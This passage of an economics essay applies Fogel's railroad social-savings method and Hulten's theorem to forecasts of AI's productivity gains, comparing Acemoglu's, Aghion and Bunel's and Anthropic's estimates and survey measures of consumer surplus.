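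Donaldson and Hornbeck then estimated how much land values rise with market access. In their model, workers can move and capital earns the same return everywhere, so landowners bear the whole loss if railroads disappear. The fall in land values would have cost 3.2% of GNP a year.

This is close to Fogel's 2.7% for farm products without new canals, though the two methods are very different. Both assume that, outside transport, an extra dollar spent on labor or materials produces exactly a dollar's worth of goods. If that assumption is wrong, both estimates miss the same gains, and their agreement is not strong support for a small figure.

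### When extra output is worth more than it costs

An invented example with two industries, transport and plow making, shows what social-savings estimates could miss. Each plow costs $8 in materials and labor to make but sells for $10 at the workshop, because there are too few makers for competition to force the price down. Delivery to a farm costs $4 by wagon and $1 by train. Farmers buy 1,000 plows when the delivered price is $14 and 2,000 when it is $11.

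The social saving of the railroad is $3 × 2,000, or $6,000. Farmers gain $3,000 on the first 1,000 plows and, if demand rises evenly, $1,500 on the other 1,000. If plows sold at cost, this $4,500 would be the whole gain, and $6,000 would be a safe upper limit. But the makers also earn $2 above the cost of materials and labor on each of the 1,000 extra plows, which brings the total gain to $6,500.

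The result depends on how many plows farmers would have bought without the railroad.

| Plows sold without a railroad | Social saving | Gain to farmers | Extra gain to makers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | $6,000 | $4,500 | $2,000 | $6,500 |
| 200 | $6,000 | $3,300 | $3,600 | $6,900 |

Fogel and his critics had agreed that a stronger response to price makes the true gain smaller, but here it makes the gain larger. Rotemberg calls this reversal striking in *Railroads and the Rise of American Manufacturing*. With demand like this, the total exceeds the social saving only if the makers' margin is more than half of the saving on transport. The $2 margin here is more than half of the $3 saving, but if the margin had been $1, Fogel's bound would have held.

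The total also depends on where the extra materials and labor come from. In the example, they were worth only $8 per plow in their previous use. If they had instead come from stove makers who were also turning $8 of inputs into $10 of goods, the country would lose a $2 margin on stoves for every $2 margin it gained on plows, and the total would again be $4,500.

### From 3% to 27%

Hornbeck and Rotemberg looked for this effect in the manufacturing censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880. They collected data on factories' revenue and their spending on materials, labor and capital in 1,802 counties. Spending averaged about 80% of revenue. They interpret the remaining 20% as a sign that factories were using too few inputs, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or because they could charge more than their costs.

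A county's productivity here means its revenue minus its spending on inputs. When a county's market access grew by one standard deviation more than that of others in the same state, its revenue and each kind of spending rose by 16 to 20% more, and its productivity rose by 20% more. Most of this productivity gain came from using more inputs, not from getting more out of each one, and the gap between the value and the cost of inputs did not shrink.

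The result could be misleading if railroad companies chose counties that were about to grow anyway. With detailed controls for railroads in and around each county, the estimate falls from 20% to 14%. Another test, which uses only differences due to how well waterways had previously served each county, gives 22%, with a range of 3 to 44%. The direction of the effect therefore seems secure, but its size is less certain.

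Comparing counties cannot show how railroads affected the whole country, because one county may have grown at another's expense, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg used a model. They estimate that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been lower by 26.7% of GDP, or $3.2 billion. An earlier version, summarized by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, gave 25%. The 5,000 miles of extra canals that Fogel proposed would have reduced the loss only to 23.5%, although in his own calculation they more than halved the saving from railroads on trade within regions. In *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, a lecture on these results, Hornbeck (2025) concluded that social savings "are not a meaningful upper bound".

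Most of the 26.7% comes from multiplying three numbers:

- Across the whole economy, the average gap between what inputs produce and what they cost is 0.132 of revenue.
- Without railroads, the use of inputs falls by about two-thirds, or 1.11 in natural logarithms.
- Total revenue is 1.6 times GDP, because firms also sell to each other.

The product is 0.234, which corresponds to a fall of 21%. The rest of the loss occurs because the remaining inputs shift toward counties with smaller gaps.

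The correction for market power works through the same mechanism, but it would add only a tenth to the gain from cheaper transport, or about 0.3% of GNP on a gain of 3%. The much larger result comes mainly from the two-thirds fall in inputs, which depends on what happens to the population.

| Assumption | Productivity loss without railroads |
|---|---|
| Main estimate (population 66% lower) | 26.7% |
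| The same, but no gaps in farming | 16.5% |
| Population 33% lower | 14% |
| Population unchanged | 5.5% |
| No gaps in any industry | 0% |

The main estimate assumes that, without railroads, people would leave the United States or never arrive until those who remained were as well off as they were with railroads. The 26.7% is therefore a loss of total output beyond the cost of inputs, and it does not mean the average worker would have been 27% poorer. The missing people would have produced something elsewhere, so the loss is to the United States and not to the world. Hornbeck and Rotemberg acknowledge that this scenario is extreme, but so is the opposite one, in which no one leaves. Removing only immigrants and their American-born children makes the population about a third smaller and reduces the estimated loss to 14%.

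Fogel's calculation kept the economy's activities as they were, so the estimate with an unchanged population is the closer comparison. Adding the 5.5% to his 2.7% for transport costs gives 8.2%, three times his figure. Workers lose much more in the model, where their real wages fall by 33% because people crowd into fewer places and goods become more expensive.

The size of the gaps is also uncertain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had no detailed data on farmers' costs, so they assumed that each county's farms had the same gaps as its factories. Without that assumption, the loss is 16.5%. They also measure the gap as revenue that spending does not account for, so any cost the census missed counts as part of it. If half of the 0.132 were missing costs, the 21% would fall to about 11%. They mainly checked capital and labor, the inputs whose costs are hardest to measure, and found losses of 20 to 24%.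 Their published margin of error, 24.7 to 26.9%, covers only chance variation in the measured gaps and does not account for uncertainty in these assumptions.

Even the lower estimates in this range are several times as large as the 3% from land values, so Fogel's bound fails unless the gaps are small or few inputs respond. There is no reason to expect smaller gaps today, since Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the gap in American manufacturing at around 0.3 in 1997, compared with the 0.2 they found for the nineteenth century.

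## Forecasts of AI's effect from task-level cost savings

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity use a method similar to Fogel's. They estimate how much AI lowers the cost of particular tasks and multiply that saving by the tasks' share of the economy. Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years comes from this method. But Fogel used the quantity of transport after the railroads came, which gave an upper bound on the savings. AI forecasters have to use the economy as it was before AI, so their method gives a lower bound.

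### From a social saving to a productivity gain

Crafts rewrites the social saving in terms of productivity. If wages and the cost of capital stay the same and competition keeps prices equal to costs, an industry that becomes twice as productive halves its price. The old price divided by the new one, *p*₀/*p*₁, therefore equals the new productivity divided by the old, *A*₁/*A*₀. With *q*₁ as the quantity after the innovation, this gives

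social saving / GDP = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *q*₁ / GDP = (*A*₁/*A*₀ − 1) × (*p*₁*q*₁ / GDP)

The last term is the industry's share of GDP after the innovation. On the island, translation became four times as productive and its share of GDP ended at 3%, so the social saving is (4 − 1) × 3%, the same 9% as before.

Crafts credits James Foreman-Peck with applying this identity. An earlier study had estimated the social saving of British rail freight at 4.1% of national income in 1865. Foreman-Peck used the railways' productivity growth to extend the estimate to 1890 and got 10.2%.

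An industry's contribution to a country's growth can differ widely from the social saving from using its products there if the country exports most of them. In the late 1990s, productivity growth in Ireland's computer and telecommunications industry added 3 percentage points a year to Irish growth. The social saving from using such equipment in Ireland added only about 0.4 points a year, because most of the benefit of falling prices went to foreign buyers. By the same logic, a country that imports its AI could gain a lot without having a productive AI industry.

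### Hulten's theorem

AI forecasters usually justify their method with a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes in an efficient economy, a productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate productivity by that gain times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. For an economy made of tasks, this becomes

change in ln TFP = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × change in ln productivity of the task)

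If electricity is 4% of the economy and becomes 1% cheaper to produce, TFP rises by 0.04%, regardless of which industries use the electricity or how easily they could do without it. In an efficient economy, workers and machines are already where they add the most value. A small improvement moves only a few of them, which changes total output very little, so forecasters can ignore those moves.

Acemoglu meets the theorem's conditions by assuming competitive markets and constant returns to scale. If inputs produce more value than they cost, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg found in their railroad data, AI could raise productivity more than the theorem implies where it leads firms to use more inputs, and less where it leads them to use fewer.

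The other important condition is that the change is small. This is reasonable for the 14% cost saving Acemoglu uses, but much less so for some newer estimates.

### How Acemoglu gets 0.66%

Acemoglu needs to know what share of the economy AI will affect within ten years and how much it will cut costs there. He estimates the share from two studies.

Eloundou and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The ratings cover what language models and image recognition could do, alone or with software that people might build on them. Acemoglu counts only tasks in which AI could affect more than half of the activities. Weighted by wages, these tasks make up 20% of the economy.

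Companies will automate only some of the tasks they could. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that automation would be profitable for 23% of the tasks where it was possible. Acemoglu applies the 23% to all kinds of AI because he has no other source, and he admits that this is "not an innocuous step". Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

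For the saving on each task, he draws on three studies that compared workers with and without an AI tool.

- Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then ran on a version of GPT-3, finished in 55.8% less time.
- Noy and Zhang gave office professionals writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher.
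- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed a company that gave some of its customer-service staff an AI assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose by 14% on average, but the best fifth of the staff did not improve at all.

Acemoglu leaves out the programming study because its task was so narrow and well suited to the tool. The other two studies average a 27% saving in labor. Since labor is 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, the saving in total cost is 14.4%.

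This 27% average mixes two measures. The 40% for writers is a reduction in time, while *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes the customer-service result as a 14% rise in productivity, which would reduce time per case by only 12%. Correcting for this lowers the average only to 26%, but the choice of measure matters a great deal for larger gains.

The forecast is then 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% more TFP after ten years. Including the programming study would raise it to 0.89%. If investment keeps pace with output, a 0.66% TFP gain raises GDP by about 1.1%.

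Acemoglu also thinks the experiments chose tasks that are unusually easy for AI. He calls a task easy, like boiling an egg, if success is simple to observe and depends on only a few things. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because it depends on the patient's history and often nobody learns the right answer. AI would have to learn from what doctors usually do, and would perform about as well as an average doctor. He assumes a labor saving of only 7% on hard tasks, which lowers the forecast to below 0.53%.

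The 7% is a guess, since AI had barely affected hard tasks when he wrote. An AI that only matched the average doctor could still save a lot of money if it cost much less, so average performance is a weak reason to expect a small saving.

### Other inputs to the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula and get a TFP gain about ten times as large as his. The table replaces his inputs with theirs one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

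| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 0.66% |
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Labor saving per task | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Spread over ten years, 6.8% is 0.68 percentage points a year. Varying the inputs within the published estimates gives a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

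The largest change, to 60% exposure, is also the least convincing, because the figure comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks people do in them. Exposure in this broad sense doesn't necessarily mean that AI saves 40% of the labor.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. The 23% is the share of tasks where computer vision would be profitable at current costs, so using it for the next decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. They cite an estimate that the cost of computing falls by 22% a year, which would make automation profitable in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost, since companies also pay for programming and data. He tests a decline of 10% a year, which raises his forecast to about 0.9%. Using Aghion and Bunel's 50% with his other inputs would raise it to 1.4%.

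Their labor saving is larger because they include the programmers and use 25% for customer service. They use 25% because the effect there grew during the first months.

In *Miracle or Myth*, OECD economists also account for likely adoption rates and the links between industries that buy from each other. They forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which is between the other two forecasts.

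### Estimates from conversations with Claude

In late 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used a sample of 100,000 real conversations instead of experiments. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long a professional would need for the task without AI and how long the user had taken with AI. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the average time saving was 80%.

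Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and weighted each task by wages and its share of working time. It counted tasks missing from the sample as having no gain. Assuming that the whole economy adopts AI over ten years and that AI does not improve, Anthropic estimates that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth and about 1.1 points to annual TFP growth.

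This forecast differs from Acemoglu's for several reasons. Anthropic's result would imply that the affected tasks make up 11.2% of the wage bill if each task had the average saving of 80%. The table uses that share to convert one forecast into the other.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | TFP gain over ten years after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 0.66% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
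| Labor saving per task | 27% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Saving measured as a logarithm | 0.80 | 1.61 | 9.6% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 60% | 10.8% |

The 80% saving triples the estimate, but there are good reasons to think that the saving is too high. It doesn't include the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation. People also tend to use Claude for tasks where they expect it to help. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and one found a loss of time, although many of the trials used older models.

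Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. This is good evidence that Claude can tell long software tasks from short ones, but not evidence about the 80% figure, which also depends on how long people take with AI.

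A later survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), provides a rough check. It asked people how much faster AI makes the tasks it is suited for. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it reduces the time a task takes by at least 75%, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Many heavy users therefore seem to save around 80%, but savings that large seem unusual for everyone else.

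### When the savings are large

Measuring the saving as a logarithm doubles the estimate again. An 80% saving in time means that a worker can do five times as much per hour, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, about twice 0.80. The two measures differ little for small savings, such as Acemoglu's 14.4%, for which the logarithm is 0.156.

Which measure is better depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to larger changes in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). Suppose that σ is the same between all tasks and that workers can move freely between them. If a task has a share *s* of the economy and its productivity rises by *a* in logarithms, their result becomes

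change in ln output ≈ *sa* + ½(σ − 1)*s*(1 − *s*)*a*²

The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second accounts for how the task's share changes as the task gets cheaper, which makes each further improvement worth less if σ is below one and more if σ is above one.

Electricity is a good example of a σ below one. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, quote the economist Larry Summers, who imagined an economy losing 80% of its electricity. Since electricity is only 4% of the economy, a simple calculation gives a loss of about 3%, but Summers pointed out that little of the economy would be left. Five times as much electricity would help much less than losing most of it would hurt, because people would still need everything else.

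Part of the damage in a blackout comes from the lack of time to adjust. Elliott and Jackson estimate that a 5% fall in productivity in making integrated circuits would cost about $25 billion in the long run, as Hulten's theorem implies. A sudden 5% shortage would cost $250 billion, because it would halt the production of goods that need the circuits. Forecasts of AI's effect over a decade are closer to the long-run case.

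For example, a company might find customers through either phone calls or personal letters, with a σ above one between them. If AI cuts the cost of letters by 80%, the company can move most of its budget from calls to letters. Its gain is then much larger than 80% of what it used to spend on letters.

The next table shows the size of these effects for a task that starts as 5% of the economy and becomes five times as productive. It uses the exact formula for a constant σ, in which output is multiplied by [1 − *s* + *s* × 5^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)), or by 5^*s* when σ is one.

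| σ | Task's new share | True gain in output | Old share × cost saving | Fogel's formula, with the new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 4% | 9% |
| 1 | 5% | 8.4% | 4% | 20% |
| 2 | 21% | 20% | 4% | 83% |

Multiplying the old share by the percentage of cost saved gives 4% whatever σ is, and the true gain is always larger. Businesses could keep doing exactly what they did before and gain 4%, so they change what they do only if they gain more that way. Fogel's formula overstates the gain because it values every new use at the old cost.

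The logarithm gives 8.4%, which is correct only if σ is one and too high if σ is lower. Acemoglu cites an estimate of about 0.5. Anthropic's 1.8 points are therefore not a lower bound, even if the 80% saving is right, though Anthropic suggested that the figure could become "an approximate lower bound" as AI improves. Its method also raises the figure by assuming that everyone adopts AI and by leaving out the time people spend checking AI output.

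### Adjusting for failures and bottlenecks

Anthropic revised its estimate in January 2026 using a million conversations and a million records from its API, the service through which businesses build Claude into their own software. The revision addresses two of the main objections. Claude sometimes fails, so Anthropic multiplied the gain on each task by the success rate. Some tasks within a job may also hold back the rest, so Anthropic tried different values of σ.

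| Assumptions | Conversations | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method (σ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, adjusted for success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| σ = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

*Extra growth in US labor productivity, percentage points a year for ten years*

The σ here applies to tasks within an occupation. A teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, which suggests that σ is below one.

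Anthropic's formula for this case holds the time workers spend on each task fixed. When σ is 0.5, it gives a job's overall speedup as 1 divided by the sum of (task's share of time / task's speedup). That sum is the time a worker would need to do the same work as before. So the 0.9 in the table amounts to counting the hours saved on an unchanged job, which makes it the closest of these figures to a floor for the given time savings. The earlier table's estimate agrees, since 80% of 11.2% is 9% over ten years.

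The estimates also depend on how Anthropic treats rare tasks. It counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations out of a million, and chose that cutoff because the result matched the earlier 1.8 points. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations gives about 5 points a year. That is surely too high, because a few conversations about a task don't show that AI can speed it up wherever people do it. But the true share of affected tasks could easily be larger than the 200-conversation cutoff implies.

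Anthropic's experience provides some evidence of bottlenecks. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per employee rose, but human attention became scarce. Even nontechnical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is work that older lists of tasks do not include.

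### A floor for the formula, but not for the forecast

Acemoglu measures savings as percentages of cost and weights them by shares from before AI, so his formula gives a lower bound on the gain from the cost savings he assumes. With his inputs, that bound is very close to the true gain. His estimate of 0.66% would rise to 0.69% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5 and to 0.77% if it were 2, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

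Acemoglu nevertheless considers 0.66% "likely to be an upper bound", partly because he expects hard tasks to bring smaller savings. He also notes that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and that reorganizing a company around a new technology is slow and expensive. These are reasons to lower the forecast's inputs, but cheaper AI and a longer list of tasks would raise them, so 0.66% is an estimate and not an upper or lower bound.

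The formula also leaves out any effect of AI other than making existing tasks cheaper. Acemoglu writes that new tasks could raise productivity by more than the savings on old ones, but he does not include them. He expects some new tasks to be harmful, such as manipulating people online. He also assumes that AI will not change science and invention enough to matter within ten years.

The formula captures a level effect, a one-time rise in productivity. Baily and colleagues give the example of the light bulb, which made almost all workplaces more productive but brought no further direct gains once every workplace had it. If AI keeps improving or leads to other inventions, an estimate of one-time savings on a fixed list of tasks leaves out the later gains.

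### How quickly the inputs can change

The tools in Acemoglu's experiments date from 2023 or earlier and helped people with parts of their work. AI agents now attempt whole projects. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

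An invented example shows how a success rate translates into a cost saving. Suppose a client tries AI on every project before hiring a freelancer. Running the AI and checking its work costs 15% of the freelancer's fee, and the client pays the full fee whenever the AI fails.

| AI's success rate | Cost of AI and checking | Cost of freelancers | Total, as % of the old cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 15% | 97.5% | 112.5% |
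| 41.3% | 15% | 58.7% | 73.7% |

At the 2025 success rate, the client is better off not using AI. At the 2026 rate, the client saves 26%, about the same as the 27% in Acemoglu's forecast. An improvement in AI can therefore matter mostly by making AI worth using for more tasks, even if the average saving across the tasks where it is worth using barely changes.

The index covers only projects that people can do remotely on a computer, so it excludes work such as nursing and construction. It also doesn't show how quickly clients will switch to AI. But it is strong evidence against holding the share of profitable tasks fixed for ten years, as Acemoglu's main forecast does. It also weakens his argument about hard tasks, since many freelance projects have no simple measure of success.

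In June 2026, a few months before that score, Acemoglu repeated his forecast almost unchanged. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with companies profitably automating about 5% of tasks. He argued that automation raises productivity only if machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that the cost of fitting AI into a business can use up the gain. He thought current models still handled context and judgment badly. For really large gains from automation, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

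His own formula gives a way to check this. Transformative growth, meaning TFP growth of at least 3% a year, requires AI to add about two percentage points to a normal rate of 1%. After ten years, TFP would be 22% higher than without AI, so the cost of producing the same output would have to be 18% lower. Labor is about 58% of costs across the economy, so AI would have to affect 78% of all tasks if it saved 40% of the labor on each, or 39% of tasks if it saved 80%.

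Both figures are far above 5%, so Acemoglu is right that savings on existing tasks can be transformative only if AI is much more capable and much more widely used than in his forecast. The formula does not rule out savings that large. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* also treats the economy as a collection of tasks, but it uses a fuller model that includes new tasks. Its results for 2030 range from business as usual to growth faster than any in history, depending on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it.

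## Calculating a social saving for AI from its actual use

The forecasts by Acemoglu and Anthropic start from the economy before AI, but enough people now use AI that an economist can apply Fogel's formula to its actual use. The formula requires three numbers for the same year: how much work AI did, what that work cost, and what it would have cost using the next-best alternative.

AI's output has no standard unit like the tons and miles that railroad companies recorded. An economist can count users, conversations or hours, but also has to adjust for answers improving from year to year. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), for example, adjust their measure of AI production for quality. The cost of AI is also hard to measure, because most people pay little or nothing for the AI they use. The cost of the alternative is the hardest to measure, as it was for Fogel.

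### AI in paid work

Hours of paid work can be used to measure quantity. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Bick and colleagues that generative AI supports between 1% and 7% of American work hours. The estimate is based on workers' own reports of how long they use AI each day.

Experiments show how long the same work takes without AI. At the 40% saving that Noy and Zhang found for office writing, an hour of writing with AI would have taken 1.67 hours without it, and the social saving is the pay for the extra 0.67 hours. If AI cuts the time for a task by a fraction *s*, then

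social saving / GDP = share of hours worked with AI × *s*/(1 − *s*) × labor's share of GDP

The table uses 58% for labor's share. Each row shows the result if AI saves as much time in all AI-assisted work as it did in one kind.

| Source of the time saving | Extra hours per hour worked with AI | If AI supports 1% of hours | If AI supports 7% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support (14% more productive) | 0.14 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
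| Office writing (40% less time) | 0.67 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Simple programming (55.8% less time) | 1.26 | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Conversations with Claude (80% less time) | 4 | 2.3% | 16% |

*Illustrative social saving of AI at work, % of US GDP, before subtracting the cost of AI*

The highest figure is more than three times Fogel's for railroads. It is almost certainly too high, because it applies Anthropic's estimated saving to all AI-assisted work, and that estimate omits the time people spend checking the results. Taking 4% of hours and Acemoglu's average labor saving of 27% gives about 0.9% of GDP, which seems more reasonable for paid work. But the figures differ by a factor of 200, compared with a factor of two between Fogel's and Fishlow's, so the saving remains very uncertain.

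### Human labor, older software or last year's model

The people without AI in those experiments still had computers and ordinary software, so the table compares AI with a person using older software. That is only one of several alternatives. On the island, the translation program costs $10 a page and a human translator costs $40. Suppose a person correcting the output of older software would charge $20 a page, and last year's version of the program cost $12.

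| Next-best alternative | Cost per page | Social saving on 3,000 pages | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | $40 | $90,000 (9% of income) | $60,000 (6%) |
| Person correcting older software | $20 | $30,000 (3%) | $26,700 (2.7%) |
| Last year's version | $12 | $6,000 (0.6%) | $5,900 (0.6%) |

*Illustrative figures*

The program and the pages are the same in every row, yet the social saving varies fifteenfold. The human translator is the right alternative for estimating what all translation software is worth, while last year's version is the right one for estimating the value of one year's progress. A small saving over last year's version does not indicate whether the technology as a whole is valuable.

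The formula is also more accurate when the alternative is close in price. If the price of translation fell from $40 to $10 in many small steps, an economist could multiply each price drop by the number of pages bought at the time and add up the savings. The total would be close to buyers' true gain of $60,000, as long as demand did not change for other reasons. *How Much Better is Bigger, Faster & Cheaper?* applies a similar idea to the mainframe computers of the 1980s and finds that better machines lowered a cost-of-living index for their buyers by about 10 to 15% a year.

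Leunig gives an example in which the earlier version of a product is the obvious alternative. Between 1909 and 1916, Ford introduced the production line and cut the price of a Model T by $786 in 1916 dollars. It sold 577,036 Model Ts in 1916, so the social saving was $453 million, or about 1% of GDP. The car's earlier price is on record, so the calculation doesn't require a hypothetical alternative, such as canals that were never built.

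Last year's AI model may not be a usable alternative, though. The best agent of October 2025 failed so often on the Remote Labor Index that a client would probably have done better to hire a freelancer from the start. So for most projects that a model can do in late 2026, the next-best alternative is still a person.

The same technology can have very different social savings in different countries. Leunig describes a study by Bakker, who compared cinema in 1938 with live entertainment. The social saving was 2.3% of GDP in the United States, 1.37% in France and 0.32% in Britain. Live entertainment was much cheaper in Britain, so replacing it saved less. By the same reasoning, AI should have a smaller social saving where skilled labor is cheap.

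Fogel allowed for the canals that Americans would have dug without railroads. The equivalent for AI is the conventional software that companies would have written, and the offshore offices they would have opened, if language models had never worked. An estimate that compares AI only with existing software leaves out these alternatives and so overstates the saving.

### Work that nobody would have paid a person to do

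If Anthropic had to replace its AI agents with people on normal pay, at six hours of agent work for every employee hour, its payroll would be seven times as large. If every American company used agents as heavily, replacing them with people would cost about three and a half times GDP. No economy could spend that much on office work. Companies have most of this work done only because agents do it cheaply.

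Fogel had the same problem with farms too far from any canal, where the loss could not exceed what the land produced. Similarly, the value of an AI-written document cannot exceed its worth to the person who asked for it.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) distinguishes two cases in a formal model. When AI replaces human work, the gain is the human cost minus the AI cost, but when nobody would have done the work otherwise, the gain is the benefit of the work minus the AI cost. Both rules assume no "model collapse", a loss of quality that can occur when AI learns from the output of other AI.

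Suppose AI writes a summary for 10 cents. A person would charge $60 for it, but the manager who ordered it would have paid $2 at most. Fogel's formula gives a saving of $59.90, but the manager is only $1.90 better off.

Nobody can find out what every summary is worth, but the elasticity of demand gives their average value. The table applies the constant-elasticity formula used for railroads to price falls as large as those AI can bring.

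| Cost of the alternative as a multiple of AI's cost | Elasticity −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 5% | 1% |

*Consumer surplus as a share of the social saving*

If the price elasticity of demand is −1, buyers gain 2.3 times what they spend on AI if the price falls tenfold and 4.6 times if it falls a hundredfold. Fogel's formula gives gains of 9 and 99 times their spending.

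If the agents cost a hundredth as much as people, a demand elasticity of −1 would reduce the absurd total from about 345% of GDP to about 16%. The total is still enormous because the calculation assumes that every company uses agents as Anthropic does. Like the calculation for wagons, it also assumes that the elasticity is constant over a very wide range of prices.

### Earlier estimates for computers

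Economists faced a similar problem with computers in banks, because a bank's output is hard to count. Bresnahan (1986), in *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, instead studied how much computing financial firms wanted to buy at each price. He reasoned that competition makes these firms act on behalf of their customers, so the area under the firms' demand curve for computers measures what customers gain. Brynjolfsson (1991), in *The Productivity of Information Technology*, reports that Bresnahan put the gains at five times what the firms spent on mainframes through 1973.

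In *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, Brynjolfsson (1994) applied the approach to total American spending on information technology. He estimated a net gain of $50 billion to $70 billion in 1987, about three times what buyers paid. Four ways of measuring this gain gave similar results, but all four assume that what businesses are willing to pay reflects what consumers gain, so their agreement does not test that assumption.

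The assumption can fail because, as Brynjolfsson pointed out in a 1991 review, companies often use information to take profits from competitors. A trader who gets news a second before everyone else can make a lot of money without making anyone else richer. Banks' demand for computers includes the value of such advantages, and so does a company's demand for AI that writes advertisements or trades stocks. The area under the demand curve then overstates the social saving.

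The broadest precedent is *It's not what you make, it's how you use IT* (Bayoumi and Haacker, 2002), which covers 41 countries. Bayoumi and Haacker combined spending data with American prices for computers, software and telecommunications, adjusted for exchange rates, and estimated how demand responded to price. They called the result a social saving, but Leunig notes that they actually calculated consumer surplus. The table shows some of their results, as Crafts reports them.

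| Country | IT production, % of GDP | Gain from using IT, 1992–99, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Singapore | 39.2 | 4.0 |
| Australia | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Malaysia | 31.5 | 2.5 |
| India | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Countries' gains from information technology depended mainly on how much they used it, and richer countries generally used more. Australia made almost none but gained more than Malaysia, where the industry was about a third the size of GDP. Over the longer period from 1985 to 2001, the American gain was 5.6% of GDP.

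The American gain of 4.1% amounts to 0.59 percentage points a year in the 1990s, when computing was progressing rapidly. Transformative growth would require AI to add about two points a year, more than three times as much. That threshold is demanding, but the contribution of computers in the 1990s is not an upper limit on what AI could add.

### Asking people what they would accept

Researchers who use surveys don't have to estimate a demand curve or choose an alternative to AI, because each respondent decides what they would do without it. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States was $97 billion in 2024. The leading companies' US revenue from these tools was only about $7 billion.

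Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the exercise with larger surveys in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each adult user whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for an amount chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The shares of people who refused each amount form a demand curve. The mean valuation is the area under this curve up to $500, and the median is the amount that half of users would accept.

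| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users, millions | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The annual surplus as of March 2026 is the mean monthly valuation times the number of users times 12. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual surplus at $183 billion as of July 2026. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July, so the increase in surplus came from new users.

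The rise in the mean between the first two surveys gives a rough value for a year's progress. An extra $26.50 a month for 115 million users is about $37 billion a year. Here too the answer depends on the alternative, since the value is $172 billion when AI is compared with no AI rather than with the previous year's AI. The $37 billion probably overstates the value of better models, because people also learned to use AI for more things.

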